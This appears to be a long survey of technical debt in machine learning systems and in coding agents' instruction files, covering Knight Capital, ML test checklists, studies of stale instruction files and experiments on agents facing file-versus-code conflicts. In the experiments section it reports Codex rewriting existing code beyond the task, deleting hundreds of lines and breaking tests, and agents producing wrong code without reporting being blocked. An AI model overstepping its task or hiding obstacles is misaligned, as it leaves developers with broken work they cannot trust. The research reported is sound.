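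In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one server. No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation, although other groups at Knight had written procedures for this kind of work. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

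The programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending small orders for customer orders that were already complete. While trying to find the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so Power Peg began to run on those as well. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

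Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the fault in Power Peg. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag could not have reactivated it. Knight presumably left the unused code in place because it had caused no visible trouble for nine years.

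Knight's written description of its risk controls was also incomplete and partly inaccurate, and staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

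Knight is an imperfect example of the debt in machine learning systems. Sculley and colleagues attribute Knight's loss to obsolete experimental code, but Power Peg was a retired feature, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that SMARS used machine learning. The case does show that a single flag can activate code that nobody has run for years.

### Removing inputs, freezing them and tracking who uses them

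Sculley and colleagues suggest remedies for most of these problems but don't report a trial of any. To find underused inputs, they recommend regularly testing the model with one input removed at a time. If the shop's model catches 90.0% of frauds with all its inputs and 89.9% without the customer's time zone, the time zone is probably not worth maintaining. The test can mislead if two inputs carry the same information, because removing either one makes no difference even when removing both would make the model worse. The same problem arises when an instruction file with redundant lines is tested by removing one line at a time.

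A team can protect a model from unstable inputs by keeping a frozen version of each input and adopting a new version only after testing it. The fraud model would then have kept receiving distances in miles until its maintainers were ready to switch to kilometres. However, the frozen version gets older, and the team may have to maintain several versions at once.

The main remedy for undeclared consumers is to control who can read a model's output. Engineers can also label data sources and inputs so that a program can trace what depends on them. Deleting a source or input is then much safer, because the maintainer can see what would break. Settings should go through code review, and a program should be able to detect the ones that have no effect.

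Sculley and colleagues also want teams to reward people for deleting inputs and reducing complexity as much as for improving accuracy. Infosys's experience with rewards suggests some caution, since a team that rewards deletion could lose things it needs. Rewarding only deletions that have passed a test, such as the one with the customer's time zone, would be safer.

### A checklist of 28 tests

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai, Sculley and colleagues, 2017) turned much of this advice into a checklist. It has four sections of seven tests each, on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for having a system run it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team can't make up for poor monitoring with more tests of its data. If the shop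 had 4 points for data, 3 for model development, 3.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring, its score would be 0.5, which on the checklist's scale means there may be serious holes in reliability.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that their checklist of tests helped even experts. Google had a strong culture of testing, but no test on the list was in use at more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered a thousand lines of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Several teams had assumed that the larger service supplying their data would detect any problems with it. Others relied on the engineers of the larger system that used their predictions to catch problems. GitLab's untested backups were also nobody's clear responsibility.

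One of the tests Breck and colleagues describe could be adapted to knowledge stores. A team runs models of different ages on a small share of its live traffic and compares the results to see how old a model can get before its predictions become unacceptable. Similar measurements for runbooks or instruction files would give a team a basis for choosing review dates. Breck and colleagues also mention that if an engineer retrains a model by hand once or twice a year and then leaves, even carefully written instructions for retraining it may no longer work.

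The scores agreed with Google's own impressions of its systems, but Breck and colleagues did not test whether systems with higher scores fail less often.

### Debt that developers admit

Researchers have since looked for technical debt in open-source machine learning projects. Most of it is hard to detect automatically, so they count the comments in which developers admit to it, often with a word such as TODO or HACK. In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) set out to check whether the problems in the Google paper occur in real projects. They ran a text classifier on the comments in 318 machine learning projects and 318 other projects, all in Python. It flagged 1.87% of comments in the machine learning projects and 0.93% in the others.

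They then read 611 of the flagged comments from machine learning projects. About 40% were false alarms or too vague to classify. They report no similar check of the other projects, so if the classifier raises more false alarms on machine learning code than on other code, the true ratio is less than two to one. Of the comments they could classify, 12% concerned configuration, such as a developer's remark that 300 rounds of training seemed "good enough". This partly supports the claim that configuration is a common source of debt.

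However, comments cannot reveal most of the other problems. A developer who doesn't know that the warehouse reads the fraud scores will not comment on it. Comments that admit technical debt can also become outdated. Bhatia and colleagues found a comment about the need to add a feature that somebody had already added.

Other researchers have extended the list of debt types. *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (OBrien, Biswas and colleagues) divides the debt that developers admit to in machine learning software into 23 types. *An empirical study of refactorings and technical debt in Machine Learning systems* (Tang, Khatchadourian and colleagues, 2021) adds seven categories and finds that developers reorganised configuration and model code more than anything else.

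*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison and added projects built around large language models. With 159 projects in each group, the classifier flagged 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects, 4.10% in the other machine learning projects and 3.23% in the rest. The machine learning projects came from Bhatia and colleagues' list, but their percentage was more than double that in the earlier study. Some of that increase may come from differences in counting, so small gaps between the groups are weak evidence of a real difference.

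In a sample of flagged comments, 44% were false alarms. Of the 143 comments left after the researchers removed these and the vague ones, 22.4% belonged to types specific to language-model projects. Half of those were about waiting for other people's software to change, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated" (Accelerate is a library for running models). This comment includes the condition for deleting it, which would also be useful in the notes that agents save about workarounds.

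In the language-model projects, developers removed 49.1% of all flagged comments but only 4.2% of those that came first in their file. Selvanayagam and colleagues infer that early compromises tend to become permanent. The percentages for first comments were just as low in the other two groups, so the pattern has little to do with language models. The timing data may also contain errors. In the language-model projects, the median file supposedly went 1,144 days before its first flagged comment, but the researchers selected projects from after November 2022 and finished collecting data in early November 2025, less than 1,144 days later.

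### Debt in prompts and agent systems

In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) classified 998 comments in which developers admitted to debt, taken from a collection of 93,142 Python files from January 2024 that work with language models. Prompts, the instructions and other text that a program sends to a model, accounted for 6.6% of the comments, more than any other type specific to language models. One developer had left a reminder to fix cases in which the program made the prompt too long. Settings accounted for 4.5%, frameworks that connect programs to models for 4.3%, cost for 2.1%, and training or examples for 0.6%. The remaining comments, about 82%, did not fall under any type specific to language models.

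*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that developers leave most prompt debt unmentioned. Its examples include prompts without an owner and phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!". Prompts often don't record why a phrase is there, even though their ordinary language makes them look self-documenting. The claim is hard to test with comments, which only show the debt developers did admit. It is still plausible, because someone who inherits an unexplained phrase may not realise that anything is missing.

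Work on agent systems has so far been more theoretical. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) take 31 kinds of debt from earlier research on AI and work out how each might appear in systems of agents. They expect problems such as inconsistent memories and failures that spread from one agent to another, but leave measuring such debt to future research.

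Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, propose a way to put numbers on it. They score six parts of an agent system, including its prompts, tools and memory, from 0 (well controlled) to 1 (a severe liability). Signs of debt in an agent's memory include stale entries and unclear rules about what it may write. Each score changes from one period to the next like this:

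```
new score = (1 − φR) × old score + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE
```

The first term is the debt left after clean-up, where R is the clean-up effort and φ is its effectiveness. The second is debt from the team's own edits, which increases with the pressure to make changes (X) and the share of shortcuts (Q), and decreases with the quality of the team's controls (G). The third is debt from changes to the language model or outside services (V), and depends on how exposed the agent is to them (E). The constants α and ζ weight the last two terms. The score is capped at 1.

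Suppose the shop's agent has a memory score of 0.40. A clean-up removes a fifth of the debt, which lowers the score to 0.32. Hurried new notes then add 0.06, and a change to the payment provider's service adds 0.08 by making some old notes obsolete, so the score rises to 0.46. Without the new notes it would have stayed at 0.40, because the provider's change added as much debt as the clean-up removed.

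Hydari and colleagues distinguish this debt from what they call stochastic tax, the recurring cost of retries, monitoring and human review. Some of that cost would remain even with a perfectly maintained store, because an agent can take different steps each time it gets the same request. They illustrate the model with a simulation of an accounts department but have no data from real companies, so a team using it would have to estimate the constants itself.

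### Counterparts in an agent's store

The table applies the categories from the Google paper to agents' knowledge stores. "Measured" means researchers have counted the problem in texts that agents use, or tested its effect on an agent. "Analogy only" means the resemblance is supported only by argument.

| Kind of debt | Counterpart in an agent's store | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | A new line in an instruction file changes how the agent applies the other lines | Analogy only |
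| Correction cascade | Somebody adds "ignore the rule above for refunds" instead of rewriting the rule | Analogy only |
| Undeclared consumer | Several skills depend on a file that its maintainer thinks nobody uses | Analogy only |
| Unstable data dependency | A line describes code that other people keep changing | Measured: Mehtiyev and colleagues tested the effect of pyflow's stale command |
| Underused data dependency | A line repeats a formatting rule that a linter already enforces | Measured: dos Santos and colleagues found such lines in instruction files |
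| Hidden feedback loop | One agent follows an outdated note when writing code, and another agent records the result as a convention | Analogy only |
| Abandoned experimental code | A retired skill stays in the library, and a new task happens to match its description | Analogy only |
| Configuration debt | Two instruction files for the same project prescribe different tools | Analogy only, apart from single cases such as Dawarich |
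| Hand-set threshold | A saved procedure contains a fixed value that does not suit the current situation | Measured: Mao and colleagues found leftover values in Microsoft's troubleshooting guides |

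## Coding agents' instruction files: how often they are wrong and what agents do then

In 2026 several research groups compared instruction files with the code they describe, and a few ran agents on projects whose files were wrong. The files were about as accurate as READMEs, but agents often follow a wrong line even after seeing that the code contradicts it.

### One reference in eighty, but nearly one project in four

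Treude and Baltes ran DOCER, the README checker, unmodified on the instruction files of 356 randomly chosen repositories. The files mentioned 18,048 names that were in the code when the files were created, and 230 of these (1.27%) had since disappeared from the code. The 230 names came from 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. For example, a CLAUDE.md in the Dagu project still mentioned a function called `runDAGs`, which was apparently renamed in a rewrite.

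Both percentages can be right because the average repository had about 51 checkable names. If each name independently had a 1.27% chance of being stale, about 48% of the repositories would have at least one stale name. The actual share is half that because the stale names are concentrated in fewer repositories. The median affected repository had one stale name, and the worst had 20.

Neither percentage is exact. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 stale, 12 false alarms and six unclear. The false alarms were mostly ordinary words that had once appeared somewhere in the code. If the same share, 64%, of all the flags were genuine, about 0.8% of names were stale. The share of affected repositories would also drop, to 19% or less, because at least half of those repositories had only one flag. But DOCER missed any name added to a file after its first version.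 Treude and Baltes therefore take the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate.

DOCER's results for popular projects' READMEs and wikis were worse, with 3.9% of references outdated, but instruction files are much younger.

### Wrong paths, stale and wrong from the start

Ghimire and Damian checked whether the files and folders that instruction files mention exist. The 3,602 instruction files they studied contained 41,090 such mentions, and their program could not find 5.3% of the paths. Many of these were not errors, because the text was giving a made-up example or naming a file that the project's software creates when it runs. In a sample they checked by hand, 42% of the missing paths were real errors, which puts the error rate at about 2.2%. For READMEs in the same projects, 12.2% of paths were missing and 29% of those checked were real errors, so the same calculation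 gives about 3.5%. They consider the two rates similar.

They also checked each file's history to see whether the missing paths had ever existed. Of these, 1,737 never existed while the claim was in the file, and the other 445 existed when somebody wrote the claim. Only 31% of the first group were real errors, compared with 94% of the second, which leaves roughly 540 claims that were wrong from the start and 420 that were stale. A team that checks its instruction file only when the code changes would therefore miss the claims that were wrong from the start, which are more than half of the errors, and DOCER misses them too.

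Maintainers fixed most stale paths. Of the 44,732 claims that were correct when written, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale during the study, and maintainers corrected or removed 61% of those. Most of these fixes were in the same commit as the code change, and three quarters came on the same day. The unfixed claims had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Maintainers had treated READMEs in much the same way.

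The claims that went stale did so after a median of 20 days. Ghimire and Damian conclude that claims go stale early, perhaps because teams are still reorganising the code when they write the file. The short observation period may partly explain this finding, because Ghimire and Damian followed the typical claim for only 1.7 months and had little chance to see one go stale after a year.

### Rules that the code already breaks

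Instruction files also contain dependency rules, which limit the other parts and outside libraries that each part of a program may use. A checking tool can test these rules by reading the import lines, which list the code each file uses. Ghimire and Damian found 184 checkable rules in 115 projects and confirmed that the code broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. The true number is probably higher, because the tool had missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold.

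In 26 of the 33 cases, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first instruction file, so nobody had disobeyed the rule by adding them.

Such a rule is wrong from the start if it is read as a description of the code, but not if it is read as an instruction. When the ban on the interface library MUI appeared, the project's code had 132 imports of it. By the end of the study there were 74, so the team was removing MUI. Another project's file says that the folder `pkg/og` is legacy code that the team is phasing out, but the number of forbidden imports stayed at 21. The migration may have stalled, or the study may have been too short to show progress.

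New violations were rare. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a rule and confirmed that 14 of them broke one. The rate was 0.29% (five violations) for commits with visible traces of an agent and 0.16% (nine violations) for the rest. With so few violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A catalogue of configuration smells

Programmers call a feature of code a "smell" if it suggests a deeper problem. Dos Santos and colleagues collected six smells of instruction files from 14 advice articles, then looked for them in one file from each of 100 popular repositories. A language model searched for the four smells that require judgement, and a researcher reviewed its findings.

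| Smell | What it means | Confirmed cases in 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats rules that a linter already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | The file includes instructions for a rare task, which belong in a skill | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its creation | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two lines contradict each other | 16 |
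| Blind reference | The file mentions a document without explaining what it is for | 14 |

Only nine files had none of these problems. In a typical case of skill leakage, the file for Quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, lists the steps for adding a new operating system, which few tasks require. The file for Inkline, an interface library, gives conflicting locations for new components, `packages/ui/components` and `packages/components`. Of the 16 files with conflicting instructions, 13 were also bloated, presumably because a longer file has more lines that can conflict and is harder to check.

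The catalogue lists what practitioners and vendors advise against. Dos Santos and colleagues did not test whether agents do worse when a file has these smells, so a high number of smells does not show that a file does harm.

Two instruction files can also conflict, as Dawarich's do. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject in projects with more than one file and found that 16.1% gave diverging guidance. Most projects don't have two files with separate guidance. In Zarzycki's census, 6,006 repositories had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Of these, 2,388 had both, but usually one file pointed to the other, and only 598 repositories had two files with their own content.

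### Why studies disagree on how often people edit the files

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that half of the AGENTS.md files in its sample had never changed. In 2026, Zarzycki found that fewer than a fifth of projects had left their instructions unedited.

| Study | What it counted | Never edited |
|---|---|---|
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | 155 AGENTS.md files in 2025 | 50% |
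| Ghimire and Damian | 3,602 files of several kinds in early 2026 | 38% |
| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 files from very popular repositories in 2026 | 24% |
| Zarzycki | All root instructions of popular, active repositories in October 2026 | 18% |

The files' age probably explains much of the difference, since newer files have had less time to be edited. For example, if a quarter of the unedited files got their first edit each month (an invented rate), 56% would still be unedited after two months, but only 18% after six.

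The studies also covered different projects and counted different things. Zarzycki included only recently active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, which have more people to make edits. He also treated a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set, so an edit to either counted. Counted individually, 20% of AGENTS.md files and 32% of CLAUDE.md files had never changed.

Two other figures are even harder to compare. Shanto and colleagues report that 40.4% of files had only one recorded modification, but their data comes from a collection of agents' pull requests and omits edits people made in other ways. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories never changed, but that figure also covers settings, commands and skills.

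How often people edit a file is a poor guide to whether it is accurate. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three stale lines from real projects, including pyflow's test command, and the lines had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits to their files.

### What agents do with a stale path or command

Mehtiyev and colleagues had two models fix small bugs in these projects with the line stale, corrected or removed, across 732 runs. When the line was stale, agents used pyflow's test command in 78 of 80 runs and followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two thirds of runs. They never went to an outdated code location, because the tasks did not require it. The effect of a stale line thus depends heavily on the task.

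The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run. The researchers detected extra effort only with the stale test command, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run, a third more than with the corrected line. But in 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, the model's first check of its fix ran no tests, so an agent that stopped there would have handed over an untested fix.

No agent repaired the instruction file in any run, even when it noticed other outdated parts. Correcting the stale lines eliminated the wasted work. Deleting them helped less, because agents sometimes guessed the old folder anyway. Sonnet also needed as many calls without a test command as with the stale one.

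### What agents do with a stale convention

An agent that uses an outdated path usually gets an error eventually, but an outdated convention may not cause one. If the file says to report progress with `print` and the project has since switched to a logging library, code that uses `print` still runs.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested such conflicts with a file called STYLE.md, which contained ten rules, some of which the existing code broke. For example, the rules required whole cents for amounts of money, while the code used decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. In all 39 trials, agents followed the document on every contested point. To check whether the agents were simply choosing good practice, the researchers made the document require the worse practice in some of the trials, while the code used the better one. The agents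 still followed the document.

Another comparison, covering 3,385 decisions, measured how often agents wrote the better version. They did so every time with a correct document, 33% of the time with no document, and never with a document that required the worse version. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it. But the 33% rate shows that agents often fail to pick up a convention from the code alone, so correcting the file would be much better than deleting it.

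Xu and Wu ran a larger experiment to find out whether agents notice the conflict. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code that consistently followed one set of conventions and an instruction file that asked for another. Adding the requested feature meant choosing between the two four or five times. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions. For example, some projects used logging in the code while the file asked for `print`, and others did the reverse, so a model's own preference could not explain the results.

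Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) each did every project twice with the ordinary setup and twice with an extra instruction, for a total of 320 runs. In the 160 ordinary runs, 90.1% of choices followed the file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 ordinary runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. In one final reply it wrote that existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. It followed the file less than half the time only on the conventions for money and for configuration.

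Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it rewrote existing code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one case, Codex replaced a data type called `Column` with plain text constants, as instructed, and the tests could no longer import `Column`.

A team can't count on an agent to report such problems. Mohammadi and colleagues found similar differences between agents when they removed information that a task required. Claude Code with the Opus model reported being blocked in all eight trials, whereas Codex with GPT-5 never did and produced wrong code.

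### Why the text wins

Xu and Wu blame training that teaches models to rank instructions above tool output, because the file counts as an instruction and the code only as tool output. The file's wording adds to the problem, since "Use print() for progress messages" looks like a command even if its author was only recording how the code worked at the time.

If this account is right, agents should follow the file even after they notice that it conflicts with the code, and an instruction that favours the code should reverse the result. Both predictions held. Claude Code's preamble tells the model to follow the file exactly, but it can't be the main cause, because Codex adds no such text and followed the file more often (93.9% of choices, against 86.4% for Claude Code).

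However, the second prediction is a weak test, because an agent that obeys instructions would obey a new one regardless of why it follows the file. A stronger test would be to put the same outdated lines in an ordinary document that the agent has to open, so that they too reach it as tool output.

The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues comes close to this. Neither Claude Code nor Codex loads a file called STYLE.md by default, so the agents presumably read it with a tool, just as they read the code, yet they followed the file over the code every time. The tasks apparently told the agents to reread the file, which may have given it the authority of an instruction. If that is not the reason, the wording of the rules probably matters as well as how they reach the agent.

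### The one-sentence fix

In the other 160 runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user-level instruction file, which sits on the developer's machine and applies to every project. Under this instruction, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
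|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Claude Code reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which Codex reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The sentence works before anybody has found the stale line, so it would be useful in a case like Supabase's. For 13 days after Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its skill files told agents that the dashboard used version 18 and that they should skip the newer version's techniques. An agent given the sentence would have had a reason to trust the code instead, and might have reported the outdated skill on the first day.

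### When the file is ahead of the code

In every one of Xu and Wu's projects, the instruction file was the outdated source. During a planned migration, the existing code is the outdated source. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a dialog box to the project that is removing MUI. The instruction file forbids MUI, but dozens of existing files import it. The team wants the agent to follow the file, but an agent that takes the sentence literally copies the existing code and adds another import that somebody will have to remove.

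The agent might recognise from the file's explanation that the team wants to get rid of MUI, and make an exception, but nobody has tested this. If agents followed the sentence during migrations as consistently as they did in the experiment, they would make the wrong choice about nine times out of ten.

Agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices without the sentence and the code in 91.4% with it. Because these rates are so similar, the sentence does more good than harm only if the code is right in at least about half of all conflicts, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The code is almost certainly right that often about paths, since a folder either exists or does not. Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that it is right less often about dependency rules. They confirmed that 33 rules were broken from the start, and only four others held at first and were broken later.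 Not all of the 33 describe migrations, but in the examples they inspected, the team seemed to be writing down the design it wanted.

The sentence therefore suits descriptions better than rules. Zarzycki estimates that 53% of the statements in an average project's instruction files are rules and 30% are descriptions. Language models sorted the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with them on this distinction about four times out of five. Xu and Wu also distinguish the two, and suggest training models to check descriptions against the code while still obeying rules such as "Run the tests before you commit".

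An outdated directive can look identical to one that the code does not follow yet. "Use print() for progress messages" could be left over from before the project adopted logging, or it could be the first step in abandoning logging. A stated reason would show which it is, but according to Zarzycki, 74% of the directives in instruction files give none.

An agent can check the project's history to see when the line and the code were written. If the code changed after somebody wrote the line, as with pyflow's tests, the line is probably stale. If the line is newer than the code that breaks it, it is more likely to be a plan, though it may also be a simple mistake. The dates can mislead if somebody has recently reformatted the file or moved the line.

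It is more reliable to mark the plan in the file. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The invented shop could write:

```
- We are replacing MUI with our own components in `src/ui/`.
- New files must not import MUI.
- Existing files may still import it. Do not convert them
  unless the task asks for it.
- Delete this section when no file imports MUI.
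```

The third line guards against the kind of rewriting Codex did, and a maintainer can tell from the last line when the section will be stale.

The user-level sentence could make the same distinction by telling the agent to trust the code about how the project works now, to follow the documentation in new code where it describes a planned change, and to report the conflict either way. The report is useful whichever source is right, because it shows the team which line to correct or explain. Xu and Wu have published their projects and scripts, so others could test this version by adding projects in which the file describes a migration.

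## Why old instructions are rarely deleted

The invented shop's section on replacing MUI ends by saying when the section can be deleted. Few real instructions do this, and maintainers delete much less than they add. In the recorded changes to 448 instruction files, Shanto and colleagues counted 4,297 added section headings and 1,099 deleted ones. A renamed heading presumably counts as both an addition and a deletion, so real deletions are probably rarer still. Organisations that run on written rules also add more than they delete, and researchers have followed one such organisation over almost a century.

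### A university's rules from 1891 to 1987

In their book *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), March, Schulz and Zhou traced Stanford University's written rules from its founding in 1891 to 1987. A 2003 review with the same title lists the rules they coded, from the student honour system and professors' tenure to accounting and purchasing. Vakkuri's longer review, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), summarises the findings.

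New administrative rules tended to follow problems the university had noticed, such as a loss of public funding, a rise in student numbers or more government regulation. Once a rule existed, people mostly adjusted it in small steps. The more often they had changed a rule, the more likely they were to change it again, and they tended to change related rules around the same time.

Stanford created more rules than it dropped, so its total rose, though not exponentially. Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university created new rules more slowly as it accumulated them. He argues that this happens because an organisation with many rules already has a response to most situations, so it meets fewer new ones that call for another rule.

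*Unspectacular Organizational Change in Normal Times* reports that rules in a German bank were more likely to need suspending as revisions to them became rarer. Rules that people stop revising may therefore be the ones to drop, but in instruction files, the lines that have gone longest without attention are the least likely to be deleted.

### What happened to 247,694 instructions

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked individual instructions through the history of 1,867 public repositories. A program split every version of each instruction file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, counting a slightly reworded line as the same instruction. This produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes.

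On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over the file's life. Excluding wholesale rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit. But a minority of fast-growing files pulls the average up. The median file grew by about 19%, and the number of instructions fell in 27% of repositories. At the end, the median file had 39 instructions, and a tenth of files had 131 or more.

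Of the roughly 125,000 instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and nearly a third of rewrites left the file empty.

Files started growing again after a rewrite. In 52 files with at least ten commits on either side of their first rewrite, the rewrite cut the median file by 73%. Growth rose from 2.8% per commit before the rewrite to 4.8% after it, but the second figure is a percentage of a much smaller file. Measured against the size just before the rewrite, growth slowed from about 2.1% per commit in the ten commits before to 1.2% in the ten after. Ten commits after the rewrite, the files were still 61% smaller than just before it, so a rewrite keeps files smaller for a while.

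Some of the regrowth is old instructions coming back. Of the lines maintainers added that repeated an earlier one, 60% restored something a rewrite had removed. Rewrites account for a slightly larger share of all removals, so this does not show that maintainers are more careless when rewriting than when deleting individual lines.

Unlike the university, these repositories show no sign of adding rules more slowly as rules accumulate. A file twice as long gained about 10% more instructions per commit.

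### How the chance of deletion falls with age

The deletion hazard is the chance that a maintainer deletes a surviving instruction in the next commit to its file. If 1,000 instructions have survived four commits and maintainers delete 30 of them in the next one, the hazard at that age is 3%. Chakrabarti excludes rewrites from the calculation because nobody judges each line separately in a rewrite.

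In the best-fitting curve, the hazard is about 5.8% one commit after somebody adds the instruction and halves roughly every three commits, reaching 0.8% at ten. The chance that an instruction survives every commit is 94.2% × 95.4% × 96.3% and so on, which levels off at 74.5% instead of falling to zero because the hazard shrinks so quickly. About three quarters of instructions would therefore never be deleted individually.

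The expected size of a file follows from this. Let A be the number of instructions added per commit, and S(a) the chance that an instruction survives to age a:

```
expected size after t commits = A × (S(0) + S(1) + ... + S(t − 1))
                              ≈ A × 0.745 × t
```

With a hazard that falls this fast, the file grows without limit. At five additions per commit, after 100 commits it would hold 5 × 0.745 × 100, or about 373 instructions that are never deleted, plus about six recent ones that will be. If the hazard were 3% at every age, an instruction would last 33 commits on average, and the file would level off at about 5 × 33, or 167 instructions.

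The example describes a file that nobody rewrites. Its "never" is an extrapolation well beyond most of the data, because the repositories averaged only about a dozen commits to their instruction files.

### Adding is cheap, but deleting requires the reason

Chakrabarti explains the falling hazard by forgetting:

1. An agent makes a mistake, and a maintainer adds a line to prevent it. This takes seconds, and the maintainer knows exactly why the line is there.
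2. The maintainer doesn't record the reason.
3. Some commits later, somebody wonders whether the file still needs the line. If it does, deleting the line will bring the mistake back.
4. Nobody remembers the reason, so the line stays.

In the model, a line's deletion hazard is roughly the chance that someone can still recover the reason for the line, multiplied by the chance that the line is unnecessary. Chakrabarti calls the result "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones.

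Most instructions don't state a reason, although estimates differ widely. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions, whereas Zarzycki's figures imply that about a quarter of directives give a reason. Chakrabarti's program searched each instruction separately for set phrases, so it would have missed a reason given in the next sentence. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if authors remember their reasons longer than others do.

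Keeping a line also has a cost, but it is less visible because it can't obviously be traced to any single line. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files made agents roughly 20% more expensive to run without improving their success rate.

### Why testing one deletion at a time misleads

A maintainer who doesn't know the reason could delete the line and see whether the agent does worse. This can go wrong when instructions overlap, as it does when engineers remove inputs from a machine learning model one at a time. Suppose the shop's file contains these two lines:

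```
- Store amounts of money as whole cents.
- Never use decimal fractions for prices.
```

Each of the two lines looks unnecessary when tested alone, but if the maintainer deletes both, the agent may start using decimal fractions. To be certain of finding the shortest file that works, the maintainer would have to test every combination of lines. A file with *n* instructions has 2^*n* combinations, or about 550 billion for the median file, which has 39 instructions.

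A good answer takes far fewer tests than a perfect one. The maintainer can delete the first line and, with it still gone, test deleting the second. The agent now does worse, so the second line stays. This method takes 39 tests and avoids deleting both lines, though it may not find the shortest possible file.

A bigger obstacle is that agents behave differently from run to run. If a line raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 90%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 200 runs with the line and 200 without it. Testing 39 lines this way takes about 15,600 runs, all on tasks where the line being tested matters. Jarmak suggests removing a whole category of instructions at a time instead, such as all the build commands. This takes fewer tests and catches overlaps within a category.

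If the reason for an instruction is recorded, the maintainer can skip all of this and just check whether the reason still holds. For the shop's two-second wait before retrying, that means finding out whether the payment provider still blocks faster requests.

### Other explanations for the falling hazard

The longer an instruction has survived, the less likely maintainers are to delete it. The opposite should be true if they deleted instructions mainly because they had gone stale. Limited time explains part of the pattern. When a file doubled in size, deletions rose by only about 67%, so each line got less attention. But older instructions were still less likely to be deleted after Chakrabarti adjusted for file size.

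Another explanation is harder to rule out. Maintainers may delete the bad lines early and leave mostly good ones, in which case the hazard would fall even if everybody remembered every reason. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because a curve based on it fits the data worse than the forgetting curve does. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, it scores −0.48 against the forgetting curve's 0.82 with one estimation method, but the gap is much smaller with a second method, at 0.54 against 0.66.

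The field data are good evidence that old instructions tend to stay in these repositories. But nobody checked whether those instructions were still needed, so the data give little reason to think they should have been deleted.

### Comments that the working agent never sees

To test the explanation directly, Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which some maintainers could record their reasons. It uses IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences. The maintainer, a language model, sees only a vague summary of the task and has to discover the requirements:

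1. A second model, the executor, does the task by following the current list of instructions.
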